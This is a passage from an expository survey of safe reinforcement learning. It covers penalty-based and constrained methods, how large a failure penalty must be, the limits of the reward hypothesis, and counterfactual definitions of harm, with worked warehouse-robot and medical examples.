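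The algorithms are proved only to find local optima, and some were more cautious than the limit required. With a different learning method, the CVaR limit raised the average cost by 70%, from 1.177 to 1.997, and lowered the average cost of the worst 5% of outcomes to 2.0, when 3 was permitted.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, aim for the strictest version, in which every run must stay within a budget d. They add the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at d and, after each step, becomes

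(z − cost of the step)/γ

where γ is the discount factor for the safety cost. As long as z is zero or more, the agent receives its normal reward. Once z is negative, it receives a fixed penalty n at every step instead. If the penalty were infinite, any best policy with a finite score would keep within the budget with probability 1. Real training needs a finite n, so the guarantee becomes an approximation. The penalty is also the same for every action once the budget is gone, which leaves the agent no reason to avoid further harm.

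This approach changes the environment, not the algorithm, so it works with many existing learning methods. Sootla and colleagues trained five policies per method and tested each on 100 runs in most experiments. On a pendulum swing-up task with a budget of 30, their versions of three standard algorithms never exceeded the budget, while CPO and the methods with a Lagrange multiplier sometimes did. Five hundred runs within the budget are good evidence, but they are still compatible with a failure rate of about 0.6%.

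Even in a double pendulum environment that wasn't itself random, CPO and the Lagrangian method met the safety limit only on average, by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Some of their runs looked like those of a policy with no safety limit.

Sootla and colleagues also removed the parts of their method one at a time. Without the penalty, the policy behaved like an unconstrained one. When the state didn't include the remaining budget, the double pendulum's policy became too cautious and left much of the budget unused, which made it worse at the task. Raising the penalty n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs over the budget, but the number rose again at 10,000 and 100,000, probably because such large penalties disrupt training.

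In Safety Gym, a more complicated set of simulated robot tasks, a few runs still broke the limit, although the aim was for none to do so. The method doesn't limit violations during training either.

Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, show that changing the penalty changes which constraint the agent learns to meet. They add the cost so far to the state and penalise only runs that exceed the limit:

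- A fixed penalty for exceeding the limit at all corresponds to a chance constraint.
- A penalty proportional to the excess corresponds to a limit on the average excess, which is similar to CVaR.
- An infinite penalty rules out every run over the limit.

However, the user chooses the size of the penalty, not the permitted risk. Each penalty produces a policy that is the best one for some level of risk. The theory doesn't give the exact level in advance, but a larger penalty lowers its upper bound.

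They tested the approach on an 8 × 8 grid where the shortest route to the goal crosses pits. Each pit adds between 1 and 1.5 to the total cost, and the limit on the average total was 2. Both versions of their algorithm met this limit after about 1,000 episodes. One earlier method earned more reward but had more than twice the permitted cost, and another also exceeded the limit. In a simulated traffic-merging task with a CVaR limit, their method did slightly better than a leading specialised algorithm. They didn't test chance constraints because they knew of no comparable method. They acknowledge that the penalty's starting value and lower bound may need tuning for each environment.

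## When a penalty in the reward marks danger correctly

Jiang and colleagues could not tell in advance how much risk a given penalty would permit, but theory gives a definite answer when nothing in the environment is random. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that in this setting there is a finite penalty above which the best policy never fails and is also the best of all the policies that never fail. The paper uses this result to show that, with such a penalty in the reward, the dangerous states are exactly those whose value lies below a cut-off.

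### Failure and the states that lead to it

The designer starts by naming a *failure set*, the states that the system must never enter. In one of the paper's examples, a robot drives along a shelf and breaks if it hits the floor. A robot that has just gone over the edge hasn't failed yet, but it can no longer avoid failing. The *viability kernel* is the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever, which in this example is the shelf. Every state outside the kernel is either a failure or certain to lead to one. A rule that only forbade steps into the failure set would act too late, because the falling robot would have no permitted step left.

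A policy is safe if it never fails from any state in the kernel. The original task is to earn the highest return that a safe policy can earn. Write V(s) for that return when the run starts in state s. The penalised task drops the safety requirement and subtracts p when a failure occurs. Its value function is

V_p(s) = the highest value, over all policies, of [return from s − p × γᵗ]

where t is the number of steps before the policy fails. A policy that never fails pays nothing.

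Massiani and colleagues call V_p a *safe value function* if every policy that achieves it is safe and solves the original task. The condition must hold for every such policy because a learning algorithm could end up with any of them.

The proof assumes that the designer knows the failure set, but the designer need not know which other states are doomed. It also assumes that rewards are bounded, that the dynamics are deterministic (the same action in the same state always has the same result), and that from any doomed state the agent fails within a fixed number of steps T, whatever it does.

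In continuous time, that last assumption conflicts with the smooth equations that engineers normally use. Massiani and colleagues give the example of honeybees, which slow down steadily as they approach a surface. In the equations, a bee never touches down, but real bees do because their legs reach the surface first. The researchers argue that smooth models can be good for control but wrong about how long failure takes. A system with finitely many states and actions always satisfies the assumption.

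### Why a finite penalty is enough

The argument compares what the agent can gain by leaving the kernel with what it must then pay.

1. A safe policy never pays the penalty, so its return is the same for every p. From any state in the kernel, the best safe policy earns at least V_min, the lowest value of V anywhere in the kernel.
2. An agent in a doomed state fails within T steps. Until then it can collect at most the highest reward available in doomed states, r_d, at every step. Discounting shrinks the penalty, but to no less than pγᵀ. The value of a doomed state is therefore at most r_d(1 + γ + … + γᵀ) − pγᵀ, which falls without limit as p grows.
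3. A policy that fails after starting in the kernel must leave the kernel at some step. Compare it with a policy that does the same up to that step and then stays safe. The two earn the same rewards until they part.
4. Let u be the highest reward for a step that leaves the kernel and w the lowest reward for a step that stays in it. Leaving is the worse choice if u + γ × (the highest value of a doomed state) is less than w + γV_min.

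By step 2, this inequality holds when p is large enough. Every policy that leaves the kernel then has a lower return than some safe policy, so no unsafe policy is optimal. Since the penalty doesn't affect the returns of safe policies, the best safe policy is the same as in the original task.

In theory, a larger penalty does no harm, for the same reason. It lowers only the values of doomed states, which the optimal policy never visits.

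### How large the penalty has to be

Solving the inequality for p gives a bound. Any penalty above

p* = [r_d × (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (u − w)/γ − V_min] / γᵀ

is enough. Suppose that no reward is higher than 1, that leaving the kernel earns the same as the worst safe step (u = w), that the lowest safe value is 0, and that failure can take up to ten steps. With γ = 0.9, the first term is about 6.86. Dividing by 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349, gives a penalty of about 20. With γ = 0.5, the first term is only about 2, but 0.5¹⁰ is less than a thousandth, and the penalty has to be about 2,050.

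| Steps to failure (T) | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 7.9 | 63 |
| 10 | 11.6 | 19.7 | 2,047 |
| 20 | 23.3 | 73.3 | 2,097,151 |

(Massiani and colleagues define u more broadly, so that it includes rewards earned in doomed states, although their proof needs only the reward for leaving. With u = 1 and w = 0, the bounds for ten steps would be about 23 and 4,095.)

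A short-sighted agent needs a very large penalty because it gives little weight to a failure ten steps away. Raising γ helps but also changes which policy is best for the task. Applying the penalty sooner is often easier. If one doomed state leads to another, Massiani and colleagues advise penalising the first. Penalising the robot for leaving the shelf, instead of for hitting the floor, reduces T to 0.

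Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derived a very similar bound separately. (This is Garrett Thomas, not the Thomas who worked on tests with recorded data.) In their version, an agent that fails stays in the failed state and pays a charge at every later step. If H is the longest time to failure, the charge per step has to be more than

(r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

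where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and H = 10, the charges add up to 18.7 at γ = 0.9 and 2,046 at γ = 0.5. Each total is lower than the one in the table by exactly 1, because Massiani and colleagues also allow for a reward in the failure state.

The bound also depends on the task's rewards. In the shelf example, the robot loses 1 per unit of time on the shelf until it reaches the far end, and earns 1 per unit of time while falling. The shelf is 1 unit long, the robot moves at a speed of 0.2, and the fall takes 1 unit of time. Without a penalty, a robot that looks about 1 unit of time ahead drives off whenever it starts in roughly the half of the shelf nearer the edge. Any penalty above 4.4 prevents this. If the fall took 5 units of time, the penalty would have to exceed 295.

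A second example shows how an ordinary-looking reward can raise the bound. A simulated satellite with a small thruster must hold a certain height, and it fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When the only reward is 1 for resting at the target, any penalty above 0 works, because the satellite can reach the target from every state in the kernel and can't stay there if it fails. Designers often prefer rewards that give more frequent feedback. When Massiani and colleagues instead gave a reward of 1 for being close to the target height at any speed, the required penalty rose to 111, because a satellite going too fast to avoid failure can still earn that reward as it passes through. A third version only deducted reward, for high speed and for using the thruster, and needed a penalty of 136. Until the penalty was large enough, some safe states had lower values than some states from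 which failure was unavoidable.

Rewarding states inside the kernel or deducting reward from doomed states never raises the bound, but designers seldom know where the kernel ends. They also seldom know T or V_min, so the formula is more useful for seeing what makes a penalty too small than for calculating how large it must be.

### When a low value means danger

García and Fernández objected to treating every low return as a risk. For a safe value function, Massiani and colleagues can state exactly when a low value does mean danger. Suppose the penalty is large enough that

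the highest V_p of any doomed state < V_min.

When this inequality holds, any cut-off above its left side and up to V_min separates the states in the kernel, whose values are at or above the cut-off, from the doomed states, whose values are below it. In continuous time, the inequality is the same as the condition that makes the value function safe. In discrete time, it can require a somewhat larger penalty, because the safety condition also counts the immediate rewards u and w.

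In the worked example with γ = 0.9, a penalty of 25 gives doomed states a value of at most 6.86 − 25 × 0.349, or about −1.9, while no safe state has a value below 0. Any cut-off between −1.9 and 0 therefore separates doomed states from safe ones. With a penalty of 10, a doomed state could have a value of up to 3.4, which is higher than that of the worst safe state, so a cut-off might no longer separate them.

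The threshold α applies to the average return of one policy, whereas this cut-off is compared with the best return that *any* policy could still earn from a single state. The correct cut-off isn't always 0. On the shelf, a safe robot at the edge has a value of about −0.99 because it has to drive all the way to the far end. With a penalty of 10, the cut-off must lie between about −3.05 and −0.99. For the satellite with deductions only, a penalty of 136 leaves a range from −4.54 to −4.53, which a larger penalty would widen. A cut-off of 0 would mark many safe states there as dangerous.

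The easiest case is when the task reward is 0 everywhere, so the reward contains only the penalty for harm. Any positive penalty then makes the value function safe, and a cut-off of 0 gives the kernel.

Errors in a learned value function narrow the range of thresholds that separate safe states from doomed ones. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) analyses tasks in which a safe state is worth 1/(1 − γ) and a doomed one, which fails within H steps, is worth at most (1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ). This is the case, for example, when every step before failure earns 1 and later steps earn nothing. An error of up to ε narrows the range by ε at each end. With H = 10 and γ = 0.9, safe states are worth 10 and doomed ones at most 6.5, so the method tolerates errors of up to about 1.7. With γ = 0.5, the values are 2 and 1.998, and an error of 0.001 is too large.

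Thomas, Luo and Ma use a cut-off that allows for an imperfect model of the environment. For each action, their theoretical model predicts a set of possible next states that must include the true one, and the agent assumes the worst of them. If any action still has a value of at least r_min/(1 − γ), the agent's highest-ranked action is safe. A value below the cut-off does not show that an action is dangerous, because in an unfamiliar state the model has to include so many possible outcomes that every action, safe or not, may score below it.

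All of these results concern the best return still available from a state. They don't apply to alarms that monitor rewards as they arrive, because the robot falling from the shelf receives its highest rewards just before it breaks.

### When failure is a matter of chance

*Safe Value Functions* covers deterministic dynamics only. Massiani and colleagues expect the results to extend to systems with disturbances if the viability kernel is replaced by the *invariance kernel*, the states from which the agent can avoid failure whatever the disturbances do, but they don't prove it. If there are no such states, they say that their definition of safety doesn't suit the system and that the user should limit the risk instead. (Penalties alone are unreliable for enforcing such limits.)

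In the warehouse example, leaving the shelf guarantees a failure, so the robot receives the full penalty, reduced only by discounting. A robot that drives fast receives only 2% of the penalty on average. As with the Lagrange multiplier, the careful policy becomes the better one once the penalty is above 200.

A finite penalty is enough here because the manager has only a few policies to choose from and one of them never collides. Suppose instead that the manager can set the speed anywhere between careful and fast. A setting x between 0 and 1 gives 8 + 4x deliveries per shift and a collision in 2x² per cent of shifts. The best setting is then 100/p, for any penalty of at least 100:

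| Penalty | Deliveries per shift | Shifts with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 2% |
| 200 | 10 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 8.4 | 0.02% |
| 10,000 | 8.04 | 0.0002% |

No finite penalty brings the collision rate to zero, because the first small increase in speed adds deliveries and almost no risk. The penalty sets how many extra deliveries outweigh a collision. With a penalty of 1,000, the robot accepts an extra collision per thousand shifts if it gains more than one delivery per shift. A manager who thinks no number of deliveries is worth an injury can't express that with a finite penalty, though a large one may come close enough in practice.

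Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for the smallest penalty that makes the agent minimise its probability of failure in a random environment. Their formula is

penalty = (r_max − r_min) × D/C

unless the lowest ordinary reward is already worse than that. D, the *diameter*, is the longest that a run can last on average under any policy that eventually ends it. C, the *controllability*, is the smallest difference that switching between two policies makes to the chance of ending safely, measured in the state where the switch matters most. The numerator is the most that the agent could gain in ordinary rewards, and C is the least by which a safer policy might reduce the risk. The warehouse calculation has the same form: 4 deliveries at stake, divided by a 2% difference in risk, gives 200. With a continuously adjustable speed, some policies differ in risk by almost nothing,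 C shrinks to zero, and no finite penalty is enough.

The paper's formula is better read as a sufficient penalty than as the smallest one. The paper claims that any smaller penalty makes the best policy unsafe, whatever the task, but some tasks need no extra penalty. Suppose a robot two steps from its goal earns 10 for arriving safely and loses 1 for any other step, including a step into a hazard. The best policy already avoids the hazard.

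Thomas, Luo and Ma sketch their own extension to random dynamics in an appendix but don't test it. They want the agent to prefer actions whose risk of eventual failure is below a limit over actions whose risk is above it. Their calculation works only if the riskier actions lead to failure *within H steps* with a probability that exceeds the limit even after discounting. But they also state that this probability can't exceed the limit, and if so, no penalty meets their condition. The problem is the same as with the adjustable speed, since an action just under the limit is almost as risky as one just over it.

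### Penalties during training

Massiani and colleagues warn that a huge penalty, though sufficient in theory, can in practice lead to poor exploration and to ill-conditioned problems, in which small errors in the estimates have large effects on the result. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best. Their proof does not apply when a neural network represents the value function, because the proof assumes that the values of doomed states do not affect the values of safe ones. A network that learns a very low value for one state tends to change its estimates for similar states too. They say it is an open question whether a finite penalty is still enough in that case.

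Experiments support the warning about penalty size. Sootla and colleagues found that very large penalties led to more runs over the budget. *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025) trained agents to collect data and then move to set positions. It used the same learning algorithm with three treatments of unfinished runs and compared 30 training runs of each. With a large fixed penalty meant to make them finish, the agents needed about 106 steps on average, compared with 28 with no penalty and 18 with a Lagrangian penalty.

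Nangue Tasse and colleagues found, as expected, that small penalties led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning on a grid with lava and a 25% chance of slipping at each step. Their method therefore estimates the penalty during training as the gap between the highest and lowest values the agent has learned so far. This leaves out the division by C, which is harmless only if the environment is deterministic. In a random environment, they rely on the estimate growing each time the agent accidentally enters an unsafe state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* also raises its penalty gradually, multiplying it by a fixed factor whenever violations are too large, up to a cap. The paper justifies the cap with a classical result that a finite penalty of this kind can recover the exact solution.

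Even a large enough penalty gives the agent no reason to keep away from the edge. A shelf robot could drive along the rim and still be optimal if nothing ever pushes it. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) adds a bonus for choosing actions at random, which makes the agent favour states where many different actions are safe. In its experiments, the resulting policies kept further from the constraints.

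Several papers report that penalties do better than algorithms built for constraints. Massiani and colleagues say that penalty methods outperformed CPO in a 2019 benchmark on Safety Gym. Nangue Tasse and colleagues cite the same benchmark as showing the opposite, with total cost highest without a constraint, lower with a Lagrange multiplier and lowest with CPO. Whichever account is right, the benchmark is weak evidence about fixed penalties, because a Lagrange multiplier changes during training.

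Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared their learned penalty with CPO and a Lagrangian method on a harder version of a Safety Gym task, in which a simulated robot has to reach a goal and any collision with a hazard ends the episode. Over ten training runs, CPO and the Lagrangian method still failed fairly often, even with a cost limit of 0. The learned penalty greatly reduced failures but also lowered returns. The method covers only failures that end the episode and treats them all as equally bad, though Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that breaking a vase should count for less than hitting a baby.

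Thomas, Luo and Ma tested their penalty on four simulated robots that had to avoid falling over or, in one case, touching the ground with the head. They first removed the usual bonus for staying upright so that the task reward would not already contain the safety requirement. Their algorithm earned returns similar to or better than those of several safe learning methods, including Tessler and colleagues' method, with a fraction of the failures. However, it also used a learned model to look ten steps ahead, and the other methods had no such model. A fairer test of the penalty is to compare their algorithm with the same model-based algorithm without a penalty, which learned about as quickly but failed more often.

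*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) argues that the usual safety signal, which is positive when the robot collides and 0 otherwise, makes the robot collide many times before it learns which situations are risky. The paper's penalty uses knowledge of the robot's size and speed. Near an obstacle, the algorithm samples similar situations and measures how often the policy would choose the action that causes a collision. Marchesini and colleagues report fewer collisions with this penalty than with either a constrained algorithm or a penalty based on collisions alone, which suggests that the extra information mattered more than the choice between a penalty and a constraint.

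*Position* (2025) argues against fixed penalties in deep learning generally. In one classification problem, an adjustable multiplier reached 84% accuracy at the required constraint level. Of the fixed penalties that satisfied the constraint, the one that came closest to that level reached 74%. Adjusting the multiplier made each training run about 5% slower, but a fixed penalty requires a new training run for every value tried.

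## Safety requirements that one reward cannot express

A single reward can express the rule "never fail" if the penalty for failure is large enough, at least when outcomes are deterministic. Other safety requirements allow a small risk, or concern what the agent could still do as well as what it does. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. This implies that one reward should be enough for these other requirements too.

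In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári gives two readings of the hypothesis. It may be advice that the field will advance fastest by working on problems with one objective, or a claim that one reward is enough for any problem. Constrained problems test the claim directly because they start with several rewards.

### When the user allows some risk

Massiani and colleagues give a two-action example in which fixed penalties stop working. The safe action gives no reward and never leads to failure. The risky action gives a reward of 1 and leads to failure. The reward arrives after one step and the discount factor γ is 0.1, so the reward's discounted value is 0.1. If the agent takes the risky action with probability θ, its expected return is 0.1θ. Its discounted risk, which counts a failure for less the later it happens, is also 0.1θ. The user allows a discounted risk of up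 to 0.01, so the best policy takes the risky action 10% of the time.

Now replace the limit with a penalty p, which the agent pays one step after it receives the reward. The expected return becomes

0.1θ × (1 − 0.1p).

If p is below 10, the agent should always take the risky action. If p is above 10, it should never take it. At exactly 10, every value of θ gives a return of 0. The right policy is then optimal, but so is the policy that always fails. (This treats the choice as one the agent makes once. If an agent that stays safe has to choose again at every step, the right probability falls to about 9%, and the critical penalty is still 10.)

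The warehouse robot has the same problem at a penalty of 200. The smaller example also shows that the penalty contains no information about how much risk the user accepts. A user who allowed a risk of 0.05 would want the risky action half the time, and the only penalty that makes this optimal is again 10.

Szepesvári calls the underlying mistake the scalarization fallacy. Once the Lagrange multiplier λ is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic best policy. If every deterministic policy is wrong for the constrained problem, maximising the combined reward can produce a wrong policy even with the right λ. He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each option a third of the time, Alice wins nothing on average whatever she does, so she can't work out how to play from his strategy alone. But if she always plays rock, Bob can change his strategy and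 beat her.

With a single constraint, this problem affects performance more than safety. An engineer who sets the penalty somewhat above the critical value gets a policy that stays within the limit but gives up some reward. The loss can be large; in the two-action example, the agent would earn nothing.

### Two requirements at once

Erring on the side of a high penalty no longer works when two requirements compete. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that monitors two areas. From a central hub, it must go to one area or the other. From an area, it can stay or return to the hub. It must spend at least a third of its time in each area and as much of the rest as possible at the hub. The agent can solve this by tossing a coin at every step, which leads it to spend a third of its time in each of the three places.

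Suppose a designer instead pays the agent 1 for each step at the hub, λ₁ for each step in area 1 and λ₂ for each step in area 2:

| Prices | Best policy |
|---|---|
| both below 1 | returns to the hub at every opportunity and spends half its time there |
| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | stays in area 1 for ever |
| λ₂ above 1 and above λ₁ | stays in area 2 for ever |
| both exactly 1 | every policy is equally good |

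The first three policies each break a requirement, and the last row gives the agent no guidance. If the designer raises λ₂ because the agent neglects area 2, the agent abandons area 1.

The repair is to make the multipliers part of the state. During training, the agent practises with many different values of λ₁ and λ₂ and learns a good policy for each combination. Then, in use, it repeats a short cycle:

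1. Follow the policy for the current multipliers for a fixed number of steps.
2. Raise the multiplier of any area that received less than its required share of time, and lower the multiplier of any area that received more, though never below 0.

The primal-dual algorithm makes the same adjustment during training. Here the adjustment continues for as long as the agent runs, and the multipliers act as a memory of how far behind the agent is on each requirement. Memory can also replace the coin toss, since an agent that remembers its position in a fixed round (hub, area 1, area 1, hub, area 2, area 2) spends exactly a third of its time in each place.

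Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the agent's long-run averages meet every threshold. Its reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to the step size of the adjustment. The proof assumes that some policy exceeds every threshold and that training has found the best policy for each combination of multipliers. In a simulated test, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four different areas, and it did so in all 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

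A long-run average is a sensible target for monitoring, since the agent can make up for a late visit, but a robot can't make up for a collision. The published procedure starts with every multiplier at 0, so a warehouse robot using it would begin each deployment with the reckless policy and slow down only after it had collided too often. The manager could avoid this by starting the multiplier above 200, but after that the robot would still become more careful only in response to collisions.

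This repair gives defenders of the reward hypothesis a partial answer, because the agent is maximising one reward at any moment, even though that reward keeps changing. Szepesvári thinks the hypothesis is too limiting for problems with constraints, but he points out that methods built for one reward remain useful inside a loop that keeps adjusting the weights.

### What a reward can rank

If a policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state, a designer can easily make it optimal by rewarding the agent for following it. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, set a higher standard, under which the reward must rank *all* policies correctly. They argue that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters too.

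By this standard, one reward can express a goal that combines several rewards only if the goal amounts to maximising a weighted sum of them. Maximising one reward subject to a threshold on another almost never meets this condition. It does so only if the two rewards rank all policies the same way, no policy exceeds the threshold, or every policy reaches it.

The warehouse shows why. With a limit of one collision per hundred shifts, the manager's ranking is:

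| Policy | Deliveries per shift | Shifts with a collision | Manager's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between careful and fast | 10 | 1% | best |
| Careful | 8 | 0% | second |
| Fast | 12 | 2% | worst, because it breaks the limit |

Under any single reward, tossing a coin to choose between the careful and fast policies gives an expected return halfway between theirs, so it can never be better than both.

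The theorem also implies that one reward cannot express strict priorities, such as minimizing collisions first and using deliveries only to break ties. In a weighted sum, some number of deliveries always outweighs a collision, as with the adjustable-speed robot.

Such goals are still reachable despite these results. Skalse and Abate list existing algorithms for both constrained and strictly prioritised goals, and suggest that standard gradient methods could handle any smooth function of several expected returns. A designer who keeps adjusting the reward in the hope of producing a constraint will at some point have to put the constraint into the algorithm instead.

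### The axioms behind a single reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, approach the question from the other side and work out what a goal must be like for one reward to be enough. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories, where a history is the sequence of everything the agent observed and did. The preferences must satisfy five axioms:

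- *Completeness*: of any two distributions, the user prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: if A is better than B, then a 50% chance of A and otherwise C is better than a 50% chance of B and otherwise C. The same holds for any other probability between 0 and 1.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
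- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1. The factor may depend on the step but not on the histories.

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice and guarantee that a single number can represent the value of each whole history. The fifth makes it possible to split that number into a reward for each step. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if they can be reproduced by a reward per step, with a discount that may vary from step to step.

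A safety limit breaks two of these axioms, independence and continuity. The manager prefers the careful policy to the fast one. Mixing each half and half with the careful policy leaves the careful policy unchanged but turns the fast policy into the coin toss, which the manager prefers to the careful policy. This reversal violates independence. Continuity requires some mixture of the coin toss and the fast policy to be exactly as good as the careful policy. No such mixture exists, because the coin toss is already at the limit. It is better than the careful policy as it stands, but adding even a few more fast shifts breaks the limit and makes it worse.

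(The paper shows the same failures with four short histories. Its example for continuity contains a slip, because the history it treats as breaking the constraint in fact meets it. Using one that does break the constraint restores the argument.)

A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that a sharp limit was never a sensible goal, because a collision rate of 1.01% is not much worse than one of 0.99%. A manager with consistent preferences would know how many deliveries make up for one collision and could set the collision penalty in the reward to match. This reply is reasonable where the limit is only a rough substitute for a trade-off that nobody has worked out. It is weaker where a law or contract sets the limit, since the robot then has to meet it whatever the manager would prefer.

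### Caution about risk

Some people would rather have 5 points for certain than a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists describe such caution with a curve on which each extra point is worth less than the one before. If the curve is the square root, the certain 5 is worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66.

Skalse and Abate prove that the curve can't be built into the reward when γ is at least 0.5, as it nearly always is in practice. If two rewards put all conceivable runs in the same order, then one return must equal the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant, so it can't be a curved function of the other. Intuitively, the next point should be worth less to an agent that has already earned many, but a reward that depends only on the current state and action can't take earlier points into account.

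The theorem covers all conceivable runs, including ones that a given environment makes impossible. If the agent can never return to an earlier state, as in a branching tree, each state determines the whole past, and the designer can use any curve. Designing such a reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward may not work in other environments.

The usual solution is to include more information in the state. Bowling and colleagues give an example in which the agent receives a random reward of 0 or 1 and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the user wants to maximize the expected total minus a large enough multiple of its variance, the agent should choose the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. It can't do this without knowing the first reward. If the state includes that reward, the designer can reward the agent for reaching a total of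 1.

They attribute the difficulty to the axiom about time, but a variance penalty can also break independence. Suppose the user subtracts four times the variance from the average. A guaranteed 1 then scores higher than a guaranteed 0. If each is mixed equally with a guaranteed 0, the first becomes a coin toss between 1 and 0, which scores 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5. The second still scores 0, so mixing has reversed the preference. The richer state therefore makes the right policy optimal in the example, but it doesn't make every ranking right. That is enough for most engineers, and the methods described earlier for limiting bad runs already store the reward or cost so far in the state.

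### What the agent could still do

Another kind of instruction is "You should always be able to return to the start state." It requires the agent to keep a way back open, even if it never goes back. Skalse and Abate call tasks like this *modal*, a term from philosophy for statements about what is possible or necessary. A reward function depends only on what happens, so an agent that never tries to go back gets the same rewards whether or not it still could.

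They define a modal reward as one that may depend on the environment's transition probabilities as well as on the state and action. For example, the agent could receive 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which it can't return. They prove that in any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies the same way as the modal reward. They also prove that no single ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the modal reward never really depended on the environment.

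They conclude that ordinary rewards largely fail for these tasks, because the designer would have to list every state from which return is impossible, and reinforcement learning is meant for environments that nobody has mapped. How much this matters depends on the environment. A warehouse manager with a floor plan could mark the one-way doors in an afternoon, but no such list exists for a robot exploring a collapsed building.

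The viability kernel is also a modal idea, because it depends on what the agent *could* do. Yet a large enough penalty for failure keeps the best policy inside the kernel, even if the designer doesn't know its boundary. This works because an agent outside the kernel eventually fails and is penalised. By contrast, an agent that can no longer return to its starting state may never cause an event that a reward could penalise.

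Modal instructions are useful when a simulator is imperfect. Skalse and Abate suggest telling an agent to avoid both unsafe states and states from which it could quickly reach one. If the simulator underestimates a risk, the agent still keeps some distance from unsafe states in the real world.

### Harm as a comparison

An everyday meaning of harm is that someone ends up worse off than they would otherwise have been. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a definition. Let Y(a) be the outcome that a particular person would have after action a, and Y(a′) the outcome after a reference action a′. The action harms that person if Y(a) is lower than Y(a′). For people in state x, the *harm rate* is

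HR = the probability that Y(a) < Y(a′),

and the *harm value* is the average size of the loss, counting people who don't lose as 0.

In one example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but at each point it leaves two of the four patients worse off than medication would have. Using medication the second time lowers the total to 29 and halves the number of harmful decisions. An average hides these harms because a large benefit to one patient can offset small losses to others.

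A reward based on outcomes can't measure this kind of harm directly, since each patient receives only one of the treatments. Suppose that in a clinical trial, 60% of patients recover after surgery and 50% recover on medication. Surgery might harm nobody, if everyone who would recover on medication would also recover after surgery. But the same figures are possible if surgery harms 40% of patients, because everyone who doesn't recover after it would have recovered on medication.

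Li and colleagues therefore have to assume how the two outcomes are related. If both follow a normal distribution, the harm rate is

Φ((average of Y(a′) − average of Y(a)) / σ), where σ² = σₐ² + σₐ′² − 2ρσₐσₐ′.

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σₐ and σₐ′ are the standard deviations of the two outcomes, and ρ is the correlation between them. The data determine everything except ρ. Suppose surgery averages 6 and medication 5, each with a standard deviation of 2. The harm rate is then 36% if ρ is 0, 31% if ρ is 0.5 and 13% if ρ is 0.9. The researchers recommend trying a range of values for ρ to see whether the conclusions change. They also assume that the records contain every factor that influenced both the choice of treatment and its result.

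Their method estimates the harm rate for each recorded decision, subtracts β times this rate from the outcome, and trains a policy on the adjusted outcomes with a standard algorithm. One reward can therefore express the requirement here once someone has supplied the missing correlation. The user chooses β and does not set the harm rate directly. The paper shows that each β corresponds to some limit on harm, but the two-action example suggests that a limit may have no corresponding β, because when the limit calls for a random policy, no β makes that policy the only optimal one.

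They applied the method to records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with four groups of drug combinations. With ρ set to 0, the estimates were:

| Policy | Average outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment in the records | 3.345 | 38.3% |
| Learned without a harm penalty | 6.063 | 26.8% |
| Learned with β = 3 | 5.324 | 12.2% |
| Learned with β = 7 | 5.095 | 6.5% |

The strongest penalty cut harm by about three quarters and lowered the average outcome by 16%, which the paper describes as comparable. These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the harm figures come from the same kind of estimate that the method tries to reduce, and no one can check them against what would have happened. The policy learned without a penalty also has the same reported harm rate, 26.8%, at every value of ρ, although the formula makes the rate depend on ρ. The comparison therefore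 shows how ρ affects the learned policy, but probably not how far the harm figures can be trusted. In simulations with known outcomes, which provide better evidence, the method caused the least harm of the four policies tested.

The choice of reference matters as much as the statistics. Suppose the warehouse manager measures harm by the return from deliveries and collisions. With the reckless robot as the reference, the fast robot counts as harmful in at least 90% of shifts, because the reckless robot makes two more deliveries whenever it avoids a collision. If the careful robot is the reference instead, the fast robot is harmful only in the 2% of shifts when it has a collision. The careful robot also earns 8 in every shift, so the manager knows what it would have earned in any shift the fast robot worked.

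## When the reward leaves harm out

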